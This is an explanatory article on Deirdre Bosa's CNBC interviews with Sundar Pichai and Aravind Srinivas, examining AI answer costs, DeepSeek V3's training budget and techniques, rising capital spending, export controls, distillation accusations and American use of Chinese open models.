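# Deirdre Bosa's CNBC interviews with AI executives

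## Deirdre Bosa and the interviews she records for CNBC

Deirdre Bosa is a business journalist in San Francisco. Until August 2026 she anchored TechCheck, the technology franchise of the American business news channel CNBC, where she interviewed people who run AI companies, including Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Aravind Srinivas, co-founder and chief executive of Perplexity, whose AI product answers questions with links to its sources. CNBC's audience is largely investors, so Bosa mostly asked which companies would make money from AI and whether cheaper rivals could catch them. Her guests often answered with figures and dated forecasts that can be checked against later events.

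Bosa reported on China and the big American technology companies before AI became her main subject. She worked for two mining companies, Barrick Gold in Toronto and Rio Tinto in Shanghai, took a master's degree in journalism at the University of Hong Kong, and was an anchor and reporter in Beijing for CCTV News International, according to Roush's *Bosa departing CNBC to start AI show* (2026). She joined CNBC in 2012 to cover the London and Singapore markets, and later contributed from Vancouver. Her RSA Conference biography, *Deirdre Bosa*, dates her return as a technology reporter in San Francisco to October 2016. She covered Amazon and Alphabet, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei, and start-ups such as Uber and WeWork. Her years in China come up in her interviews. In 2022, she told Pichai that she had needed a VPN, software that gets around the country's internet blocks, to read her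 Gmail there.

From 12 April 2021 to 17 February 2023, TechCheck was an hour-long live programme that aired every weekday at 11 a.m. Eastern time. Bosa, Carl Quintanilla and Jon Fortt presented it from the New York Stock Exchange and CNBC's San Francisco studio. CNBC then gave the hour to its morning markets programme, *Squawk on the Street*, and kept the TechCheck name for a short segment inside it. Over time the name came to cover what Aspen Ideas' *Deirdre Bosa* calls a "tech-industry franchise": Bosa's segments, a podcast and some longer videos. Most episodes of the podcast, CNBC's *TechCheck* (2025), lasted between 55 seconds and eight minutes in June and July of that year. CNBC labelled the longer ones "TechCheck Takes". In CNBC's *TechCheck* (2024), the label was "TechCheck+", and an episode on whether AI progress was slowing lasted 13 minutes.

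Bosa left CNBC at the end of August 2026, so her interviews there are complete. Her new programme, *Deirdre Bosa Live*, started on Yahoo Finance on 9 November, according to *Bosa’s new show on AI premieres today* (Roush, 2026). It is also a daily show of AI interviews from San Francisco.

### Short exclusives at Google's conference

Bosa's interviews with AI executives came in two formats. The shorter was the exclusive, a conversation of perhaps ten or fifteen minutes around a news event. Three of these were at Google I/O, the conference each May where Google shows developers its new products.

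Bosa interviewed Pichai in Mountain View on 11 May 2022, at the first in-person I/O in three years, and *TechCheck*, then a daily programme, broadcast the conversation the next day. The transcript from CNBC (2022) has two parts and about 3,000 words, or roughly a quarter of an hour of speech. The Nasdaq had just fallen another 3 percent, and Bosa opened by asking how vulnerable Alphabet was to a recession. She went on to inflation, hiring, app-store fees, free speech, Elon Musk's plans for Twitter, privacy, lobbying and TikTok. The interview took place six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI came up only in passing. Pichai mentioned it as something Google was investing in, and Bosa asked how it might affect the idea of open-sourcing a social network.

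Two years later, on 14 May 2024, Bosa interviewed Pichai after his keynote, and almost every question was about AI. The interview was for *Closing Bell: Overtime*, CNBC's programme for the hour after the US stock market closes. CNBC (2024) published about 1,900 words of it, or some ten minutes of talk. Google had just announced that it would bring AI Overviews, AI-written answers at the top of the search page, to more than a billion people by the end of the year. OpenAI had shown its new model GPT-4o the day before. Bosa asked what the answers would cost Google, whether advertisers were ready, and why Google did not rebuild search from scratch as Perplexity had. She also got Pichai to commit to widely releasing Project Astra, an assistant that interprets what a camera shows, within a year.

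At I/O in 2025, Bosa interviewed Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit. CNBC broadcast the exclusive interview on 21 May and released it as a podcast on 5 June, with an episode note in CNBC's *TechCheck* (2025) about Waymo's first 10 million driverless rides. Unlike the other AI companies here, Waymo offers a taxi service rather than a model that other firms build on.

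### The DeepSeek film and its vocabulary

The longer format was the sit-down interview, and the fullest example is Bosa's conversation with Srinivas about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that grew out of a hedge fund. It closes *How China's New AI Model DeepSeek Is Threatening U.S. Dominance* (Bosa, 2025), a 40-minute video that CNBC published on 24 January 2025 at 17:00 GMT. The first fifteen minutes are a short documentary that Bosa narrates, with clips of Srinivas, and the interview runs from 15:05 to 40:16. Bosa introduces it as a talk of "more than 30 minutes", but the published version lasts about 25, so either CNBC trimmed the recording or she was speaking loosely.

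DeepSeek's release of its V3 model in late December 2024 prompted the video. DeepSeek said it had trained the model in two months for less than $6 million, and V3 beat well-known American models on several math and coding tests. Most of the terms that recur in Bosa's interviews come up in this video.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. A *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, is available to customers only through its owner's service. DeepSeek's V3 is an *open-weight model*, so anyone may download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it on their own machines. Bosa's guests usually call such models "open source". Strictly, that term also requires releasing the training code and data, and Bosa pointed out to Srinivas that DeepSeek had not disclosed everything.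 Srinivas thought this mattered little in practice, because hardly anyone has the resources to repeat a training run.

A *reasoning model* is trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. This helps with hard problems in mathematics or programming, but it uses more computing for each answer. OpenAI's o1 was the leading example when Bosa and Srinivas spoke. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger one. For instance, a company might have a large model solve a hundred thousand algebra problems and then train a small model on the worked solutions. Some people suspected DeepSeek of something similar because V3, when asked what it was, could reply that OpenAI had created it. Srinivas did not find this convincing. He argued that the internet is now so full of ChatGPT's writing that any model trained on web pages will pick some of it up.

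The remaining terms come from business and trade policy. A *moat* is an advantage that stops rivals from taking a company's business. Bosa asked Srinivas what OpenAI's moat was now, and they settled, with reservations, on its lead in reasoning. *Commoditisation* happens when rival products become interchangeable and compete mainly on price, as petrol does. Bosa asked whether this was happening to language models. *Capital spending* is what a company spends on lasting assets, in AI mostly data centres and chips. In the film, Bosa says Google was expected to spend more than $50 billion in 2024. *Export controls* are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. The United States barred Nvidia from selling China its H100, then the standard chip for training large models, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the less powerful H800.

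### When Bosa and Srinivas spoke

The film was published after the interview was recorded, which affects how to read Srinivas's remarks. In the interview, Bosa asks whether DeepSeek is likely to turn to reasoning, and Srinivas replies "100%, I think they will", adding that he is excited to see what it produces next. Yet near the start of the film, Bosa tells viewers that DeepSeek has already followed V3 with a reasoning model, R1, and that it outperformed o1 in some tests. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war*, by Nover, also places the release in that month. The interview therefore probably took place before 20 January, and Bosa probably wrote or revised her narration after the release.

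Other remarks narrow the range of possible dates. Srinivas refers to the results of o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and DeepSeek's technical paper on V3, which Srinivas has read, came out a few days later. Bosa mentions that Nvidia head Jensen Huang brought up Perplexity in his keynote "the other night". Huang gave an evening keynote at CES in Las Vegas on 6 January 2025. If she meant that one, the interview took place in the two weeks after it.

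When Srinivas said that no one else had yet produced a system quite like o1, he was describing the field as it stood in early or mid-January. R1 was out by the time CNBC's viewers heard him. He had also made his forecast about DeepSeek and reasoning before R1's release, but it came true so quickly that in the film it looks like a comment on old news.

### Later episodes, and interviews by other anchors

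Two later "TechCheck Takes" episodes also use the longer format, but Bosa built each around her own argument rather than a single guest. The episode of 19 November 2025, on fears of an AI bubble, lasts 32 minutes. CNBC (2025) lists two founders in it, Amjad Masad of Replit, which makes AI tools for writing software, and Navrina Singh of Credo AI, which helps companies keep their use of AI within rules. The episode of 3 March 2026 covered AI companies that had dropped safety promises. Its featured guest, according to CNBC (2026), was Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who wrote an AI safety law. HumanX's *Deirdre Bosa* also lists a stage session with Ali Ghodsi, head of the data company Databricks, at the 2026 HumanX conference in San Francisco, but this was not a CNBC broadcast.

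Several CNBC anchors interview the same people, so Bosa can easily be credited with interviews she did not do. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke to the channel at Davos on 21 January 2026, but CNBC (2026) attributes that day's interviews to the *Squawk Box* team and Sara Eisen. Therefore, only conversations that CNBC attributes to Bosa by name count as hers here.

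### How far the records can be trusted

The two Pichai interviews have the best records. CNBC published both transcripts with speaker labels and links to video, so it is clear who said what. The wording is less reliable. CNBC calls these transcripts "unofficial", a word it was still using in January 2026, and they contain obvious slips. In the 2022 transcript, Bosa describes Google's workforce as "more than 150 people strong", but she must have meant 150,000, since she mentions 12,000 new hires in a single year a few lines later. The header of the 2024 transcript places the interview on *Squawk Box*, although the title and introduction name *Closing Bell: Overtime*. The same transcript renders GPT-4 as "GPT for".

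These mistakes are harmless because readers can correct them from context. Two figures from 2024 are harder to reconcile. Pichai first tells Bosa that Google has cut the cost of serving AI answers by 80 percent, to a fifth of what it was. Shortly afterwards he calls the company's models "about 80 times more efficient", which would put the cost at little more than one percent of what it was if it fell in proportion. He may have meant two different quantities, or he or the transcriber may have confused them. The 80 percent figure is safer to use because it is more modest and he gave it in direct answer to a question about the business.

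The Srinivas interview needs more care because its text, in *China's AI Advancements and Future Implications* from the note-taking service Coconote, has no speaker labels and runs the narration, clips and interview together. In most places the speakers are easy to tell apart, because Bosa asks short questions and Srinivas gives long answers. It is harder where they talk over each other. The words "Necessity is the mother of invention like you said" appear in the middle of one of his answers but must be Bosa's, since Srinivas had introduced the proverb himself. A little later, someone suggests that the uncertainty over whether rivals can match OpenAI's reasoning may itself be OpenAI's moat, and that could be either of them. It is therefore safe to quote Srinivas from his long answers to clear questions, but not from stray sentences in quick exchanges.

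The Coconote text also garbles words and numbers, sometimes in ways that change the meaning. "Reasoning is their mode" should be "moat", and in "the matter is catching up to OpenAI", Srinivas is talking about Meta. The worst error is in the number of GPUs on which DeepSeek trained V3, which appears as "20, 48, 800 GPUs" instead of 2,048 H800s. The correct figure is in DeepSeek's own technical report, and it fits what Srinivas says next, that the cluster was equal to between 1,000 and 1,500 of the stronger H100s.

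The only sources for the Mawakana, Masad and Singh interviews are CNBC's episode notes, which are a few sentences of publicity for each programme. They are good evidence of the date, the subject and Bosa's part in it, but not of what a guest argued, because CNBC's producers wrote them to attract listeners.

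## Can the most expensive AI companies keep their lead?

Bosa asked both Pichai and Srinivas, in different ways, whether heavy spending on AI buys a lasting advantage. Pichai's Google designs its own chips, builds its own data centres and trains its own models, while Srinivas's Perplexity pays for other firms' models and sells a product built on them.

### Pichai on the cost of an answer

In May 2024 the obvious worry about AI Overviews was their cost. An ordinary search uses an index that Google has already built, but a language model computes each answer from scratch. In the interview that CNBC transcribed, Bosa cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that one ChatGPT conversation could cost up to 1,000 times as much as a simple search. Pichai answered with his two conflicting figures, a fivefold cut in cost (80 percent) and an eightyfold gain in efficiency. He added that an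 AI answer was perhaps still more expensive than a traditional search, "but not by much".

SemiAnalysis's upper figure put the cost of a conversation at 1,000 searches. A fivefold cut would lower that to 200 searches, and an eightyfold cut to 12.5. Neither fits Pichai's "not by much", so either Google's answers started out costing far less than 1,000 searches or he was using the phrase loosely. A lower start is plausible, because SemiAnalysis was giving a ceiling for a whole chat, which may run to many exchanges, while an AI Overview is one short answer.

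Both of Pichai's figures could be right if they measure different things. A model's efficiency usually means how much computing it needs for a given amount of text. The cost of an answer also depends on the model's size and how much text it reads and writes. If Google had also started doing 16 times as much work per answer, an eightyfold improvement in efficiency would have cut the cost fivefold. Pichai did not explain the difference or give a cost in dollars.

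Pichai's better argument was that Google was set up to keep cutting costs, because it had spent 25 years building its own infrastructure. Bosa asked whether the savings came from its in-house chips, called TPUs. Pichai said that Google used both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that running the whole system together mattered more than either. A company in that position keeps the savings from every improvement in its chips, data centres and models, and can spread them over a billion users. It may also gain from commoditisation, since a price war favours the company with the lowest running costs.

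Bosa then asked why Google was adding a layer to its cluttered results page when Perplexity had rethought search from the beginning. Pichai said that in some ways Google was doing the same, since an AI Overview organises the page and includes links. Bosa asked why Google didn't send people straight to Gemini, its chatbot. He replied that search combines Gemini's intelligence with what Google knows about the web, and that people sometimes want a quick answer and sometimes want to read more.

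He left out the commercial reason for caution. Search brought in $198 billion a year, 57 percent of Alphabet's revenue, according to the *Fortune* profile *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI* (Kahn, 2025). Replacing all its links with answers at once would have put that income at risk. Google moved gradually instead. In May 2025, a year after Bosa's question, it announced AI Mode, a separate option for American users that works much like Perplexity, and left its main search page largely unchanged.

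### Why Perplexity did not train its own model

Srinivas told Bosa that at the start of 2024 nobody had been able to catch up with GPT-4. He reasoned that a start-up should not try what people with far more money and talent could not do, so Perplexity would "play a different game" and work on what surrounds the model, such as finding current information, citing sources and making the product reliable. Perplexity would then improve whenever other companies' models did. He said this had happened with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which made invented answers much rarer, and that Perplexity's usage had grown tenfold during 2024.

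He gave Kahn a different reason six months later. He said the founders made the choice in 2022, partly because they were broke and training a model could cost tens of millions of dollars, and partly because they already expected models to become commodities. That expectation is in tension with his earlier explanation that nobody could catch GPT-4, because no model gives its maker a lasting advantage if models are becoming interchangeable. Either is a fair reason for a start-up not to train its own model, but only commoditisation makes it safe to depend on suppliers, because a customer can then leave one for another.

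DeepSeek's V3 looked like evidence that AI models had become commodities. Srinivas said it was roughly as good as GPT-4o and cost customers about a tenth as much. It also embarrassed him a little. He told Bosa that if so small a team could train such a model, American companies, "including ourselves", no longer had an excuse for not trying.

### The sum behind $5.6 million

Srinivas said DeepSeek had trained V3 in 60 days on 14.8 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads), for roughly $5 million of computing. His numbers agree with those in the lab's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

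DeepSeek counts its computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on 2,048 chips. Training on all 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or 54 days. Two shorter stages followed, one to let the model handle longer documents and one to turn it into a useful assistant. DeepSeek priced all three stages at $2 per GPU-hour.

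| Stage | GPU-hours | Days on 2,048 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | 54.2 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | 2.4 | $0.238 million |
| Final training as an assistant | 5,000 | 0.1 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 | $5.576 million |

The number of days is calculated on the assumption that every chip worked on every stage. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gives 55 days, and Srinivas's figure of 60 is a fair rounding.

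The dollar figure is less certain than the GPU-hours because DeepSeek assumed the $2 rate. At $3, the same run would have cost $8.4 million. The rental rate also doesn't reflect what it takes to obtain 2,048 advanced chips. DeepSeek states that the total excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs and data. In the final stage, V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours in the table can hardly include the training of that model.

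### How DeepSeek saved computing

The first technique Srinivas mentioned was *mixture-of-experts*, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain 256 specialised sub-networks, or experts, plus one shared expert. In each of these layers, a component called the router compares the token with a stored profile of each specialised expert and scores the match. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, as does the shared one. The layer then adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) also notes. The design saves computation but not memory, because all 671 billion parameters must still be loaded.

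Such models are hard to train because the router can keep choosing the same few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model perform worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the experts' chances of being picked after every training step, slightly lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones. These adjustments don't affect how much the chosen experts' answers count. Srinivas praised DeepSeek for balancing the experts "without adding additional hacks", which is nearly right, though DeepSeek kept a very small penalty as a safeguard against uneven use within single passages of text.

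He also admired the 8-bit training. He said most American labs still trained with 16 bits for each number. Using 8 bits halves the memory needed for those numbers and in theory doubles the speed of the calculations. However, 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so rounding errors can build up and ruin a training run.

To deal with this, DeepSeek's engineers scaled numbers in small groups, typically 128 at a time, so that one unusually large value would reduce precision only within its own group. They found that the H800 lost accuracy when it added up long lists of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2 percent in one test, so they moved the running total to a 32-bit format after every 128 values. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router, at higher precision. On two smaller trial models, the training error stayed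 within 0.25 percent of the error in a 16-bit run.

Communication between chips also added to the cost. V3's experts sit on different machines, so tokens have to move between them, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that the chips did both at once, and sent each token to at most four machines.

Srinivas told Bosa that training had been mostly stable, but DeepSeek makes a stronger claim. The lab reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Avoiding this also saved money, since the design is known for sudden failures.

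### One training run against a year's budget

In the film's narration, Bosa compares V3's $5.6 million with the $5 billion OpenAI was spending each year and the $50 billion or more Google was expected to put into capital spending in 2024. Those sums are about 900 and 9,000 times larger, but the comparison is poor because the figures cover different things. V3's figure covers the computing for a single successful training run, while OpenAI's budget also had to cover salaries, research, failed experiments and the cost of answering ChatGPT's users. Google's data centres serve Search, YouTube and cloud customers as well as AI research, and they last for years.

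A fairer comparison is between the costs of single training runs. In a clip from the film, included in Coconote's text, Kai-Fu Lee, who once led Google's business in China and now runs the start-up 01.AI, puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $80 million to $100 million. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives about $100 million for the later GPT-4o. Both are rough figures from outsiders, and they may not cover the same costs as DeepSeek's figure. On these numbers, V3 was 14 to 18 times cheaper at $5.6 million. That saving is large enough to support Srinivas's point that a well-run small lab could match an expensive model, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could run a company like OpenAI on $5.6 million.

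### OpenAI's lead in reasoning

Bosa asked what advantage OpenAI had left if V3 had caught up with GPT-4o. Srinivas thought that the gains from training larger models on more text were running out, and that OpenAI had already shifted its focus to reasoning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. That work produced o1, although he said it beat Sonnet on only a few kinds of question.

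He did not expect the lead to last. At first only one or two companies had known how to build ordinary language models, then others had learned, and he thought the same would happen with reasoning. Asked whether there would be several players in reasoning by the end of 2025, he answered, "I absolutely think so." He called it guaranteed that open models would eventually do whatever the best models could do in January 2025, at a fifth or a tenth of the price. He was less sure that reasoning would ever need little enough computing power to run on a phone.

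The weakness in this argument, as Bosa pointed out, is that OpenAI could make another advance. A company can stay ahead even if rivals catch up on every technique it invents, as long as it keeps inventing the next one first. Srinivas replied only that when advances come one after another, the word loses some of its value. That may be true for someone who is happy with last year's model, but it does not help a company whose customers insist on the best one available.

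His forecast of several players came true within three months. R1 performed on a par with o1 and cost much less to train, according to *LLMs4All*. By the end of March 2025, Anthropic, xAI and Google had all released reasoning models. R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download a model that reasoned roughly as well as o1 about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. Kahn reports that Perplexity was the first company to deploy R1 in a product and show users its chain of thought.

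Srinivas deserves a little less credit for telling Bosa that DeepSeek itself would probably build a reasoning model, because the lab already had one. The V3 paper, which he had read, describes how DeepSeek used an R1-series model to train V3.

### Spending went up

Cheap models seemed to threaten the case for expensive data centres. The film discusses whether huge spending on individual models is still a good investment, and it quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who called model building "a money trap". Bosa asked Srinivas whether the big cloud companies still needed to spend tens of billions of dollars a year. He expected the leading companies to go "even harder on reasoning", because the things they had built over the previous two years were becoming too cheap to justify raising more money. He said nobody had yet shown whether weaker chips were good enough for reasoning, and that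 a company in a hurry would buy the best ones anyway.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent just over $200 billion on capital projects in 2024 (Goldman, 2026). By February 2026, their plans for the year had reached more than $630 billion (Fortune, 2026). At the end of October, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) listed $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, or as much as $740 billion together. Including Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, brings the total to $828 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes the four companies' spending as nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Compared with Goldman's 2024 figure, it would be more than three and a half times, so the two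 sources probably count 2024 spending differently.

These plans refute the simplest lesson people drew from DeepSeek, that cheap training would make the giants spend less, but not DeepSeek's figures or Srinivas's argument. Data centres both train and run models, and the published totals do not separate the two. A lower price per answer can also lead people to ask for many more answers, and reasoning models need more computing for each. Pichai could therefore be right that the cost of an AI answer had fallen steeply, even though Alphabet's capital spending roughly quadrupled from the $50 billion in Bosa's film.

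It is still unclear whether the money will earn a good return. Demand is real, and Alphabet's cloud revenue had risen 82 percent when it reported in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). But in the third quarter, four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The sums are large enough to keep most newcomers from building on the same scale, but they protect the giants less from one another because all of them are spending at once.

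### Where Perplexity stands

Perplexity has grown quickly without a frontier model of its own. In March 2025 it claimed $100 million in annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a full year). When Kahn profiled it that July, it was worth $18 billion and still losing money. One analyst Kahn interviewed thought it lacked the scale to compete and should hope for a sale to Apple. On 17 November 2026 its chief executive said annualised revenue had just passed $1 billion, according to *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026), a news item on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网).

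Most of that growth came after Perplexity expanded beyond search. In February 2026 it launched Perplexity Computer, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Annualised revenue rose from under $250 million at the start of the year to over $750 million in August, according to *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). By then Nvidia was in talks to join a funding round that would value Perplexity at more than $30 billion.

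So the product built around the model turned out to be worth a great deal, as Srinivas had argued. But Perplexity still trains no foundation model, the general-purpose kind on which others build products. It still buys answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell agents that compete with its own. Commoditisation protects Perplexity only as long as it can switch to another supplier of similar quality. Its revenue figures do not show how much it pays those suppliers or whether it makes a profit.

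A stock-market listing would make those accounts public. In June 2026 Srinivas told CNBC that Perplexity was planning to list in 2028, according to *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026), which does not name the interviewer. By November he thought it could happen as early as 2027 (Dobler, *Srinivas*, 2026).

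## Open models and China

The United States had restricted chip sales to China to stay ahead in AI, yet a Chinese lab had built a model that American companies wanted to use. Bosa began her interview with Srinivas by asking what was at stake in the race between the two countries. His answers, in the text from Coconote, add up to an argument in four steps:

1. Chinese engineers could not get the best chips, so they had to find ways to do more with weaker ones.
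2. They caught up, so the attempt to hold them back failed.
3. Developers move to open software once it is as good as closed software.
4. If the best open model is Chinese, American developers will build on it, and China will "own the mindshare, the ecosystem".

Srinivas thought this last outcome was more dangerous than anything the restrictions were meant to prevent. He wanted American companies to respond with better open models rather than focus only on bans. He also had a commercial interest, since good, cheap models from any country lower Perplexity's costs.

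### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Srinivas argued that engineers can always look for a cheaper method unless someone proves mathematically that none exists. A company that raises $10 billion and spends most of it on chips has less reason to look. V3's design partly supports his argument, because DeepSeek's careful scheduling made up for the H800's slower links between chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be speeding up China's progress.

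Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, took the opposite view in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that the controls "were not the main factor causing them to 'innovate'". He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that the big American labs had only two or three times as many. Srinivas had told Bosa that DeepSeek had about as much computing power as American PhD students, which cannot be right even by his own estimate that V3's training cluster was equivalent to 1,000 to 1,500 H100s.

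Amodei also thought V3's low cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier. Together, these estimates imply that a model like V3 should have been about eight times cheaper to train than those models. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper. The comparison looks better for DeepSeek if the American model is GPT-4o, which cost an estimated $100 million, but Amodei had direct knowledge of Anthropic's spending.

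Chip scarcity probably explains which savings DeepSeek looked for, but it doesn't explain why costs were falling, because they were also falling at American labs with plenty of chips.

### How far behind China was, and is

Srinivas told Bosa that "whatever you did to not let them catch up didn't even matter". He was using "catch up" loosely, and said that China had caught up with America only if Meta had caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei said V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* similarly matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older.

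The gap narrowed when R1 came out a few weeks later. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. It uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
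|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days by then, because the count continues until a better open model appears. Ergo's lag was 177 days, which put it about three months behind Kimi. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

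Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are harder to prepare for because the questions are unpublished, so public scores may overstate open models' abilities.

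Whether a lag of a few months means the export controls failed depends on their purpose. "The performance of DeepSeek does not mean the export controls failed," Amodei wrote. He was concerned with AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything, which he expected in 2026 or 2027 and thought would require millions of chips. DeepSeek's success with tens of thousands does not refute his argument. He wrote that a country might hide $1 billion worth of smuggled chips, but not $100 billion worth. If only the United States and its allies had AI this capable, he argued, they might use it to build still better systems and make a temporary lead permanent.

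AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. But Amodei also expected that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models only briefly, because training them would become more expensive. Nearly two years later, Chinese labs are still only months behind. American officials think this is partly because the labs have been learning from American models.

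### The copying dispute

A few days after V3's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at copying when he posted that it is "relatively easy to copy something that you know works". Bosa raised the charge more than once. Srinivas blamed V3's mistakes about who made it on ChatGPT text that people had pasted online without removing phrases such as "I'm a language model". He added that everyone in the field copies. For example, OpenAI built its products on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google invented.

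His better argument was V3's engineering. Distillation provides a lab with training text, but DeepSeek could not have learned from ChatGPT's answers how to train with 8-bit numbers or spread work evenly across the model's experts. DeepSeek could have distilled OpenAI's models and still done original work.

Much more evidence of distillation has appeared since, most of it about later models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude, then training their own models on the results, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Fox News that the labs had "distilled us at scale", though the company could not say exactly how much the labs' models had gained.

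Three American government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation that September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from American models, using intermediaries to get around regional blocks. They also said that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1, and called its $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the data.

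The dates do not fully support the charge against the original V3 and R1. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models for V3 and R1, but most of the twelve came out too late to have been used for the originals. Anthropic released Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, in February 2025, a month after R1, and GPT-5 followed in August. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have been used for the original V3. DeepSeek later released updated versions under the V3 and R1 names, and the agencies may have meant those. Even so, they date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025.

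China rejected the accusations with two arguments that are hard to reconcile. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". The commerce ministry instead defended distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*. Chen and Li also complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

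Srinivas's defence of V3 has therefore held up fairly well, but he was too generous in saying that everybody copies, given what the agencies describe. Google published its work on the transformer for others to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid rivals to train on their models' answers. If the agencies are right, distillation weakens the claim that China caught up through efficiency alone. A lab that learns from a rival's model has to wait until the rival releases it, which may help explain why Chinese labs follow so closely without overtaking.

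### Do developers move to the best open model?

Srinivas called it "historically known" that all developers switch once open software catches up, and many have switched since. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the committees' findings, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

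The committees looked closely at three companies. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash has made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defines as spending at least $5,000 on running them. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main in-house model of its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

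On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models processed more text than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to early September 2026, according to Chen and Li. OpenRouter's data overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market, because large customers often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also measures how much text the models process rather than how much customers spend.

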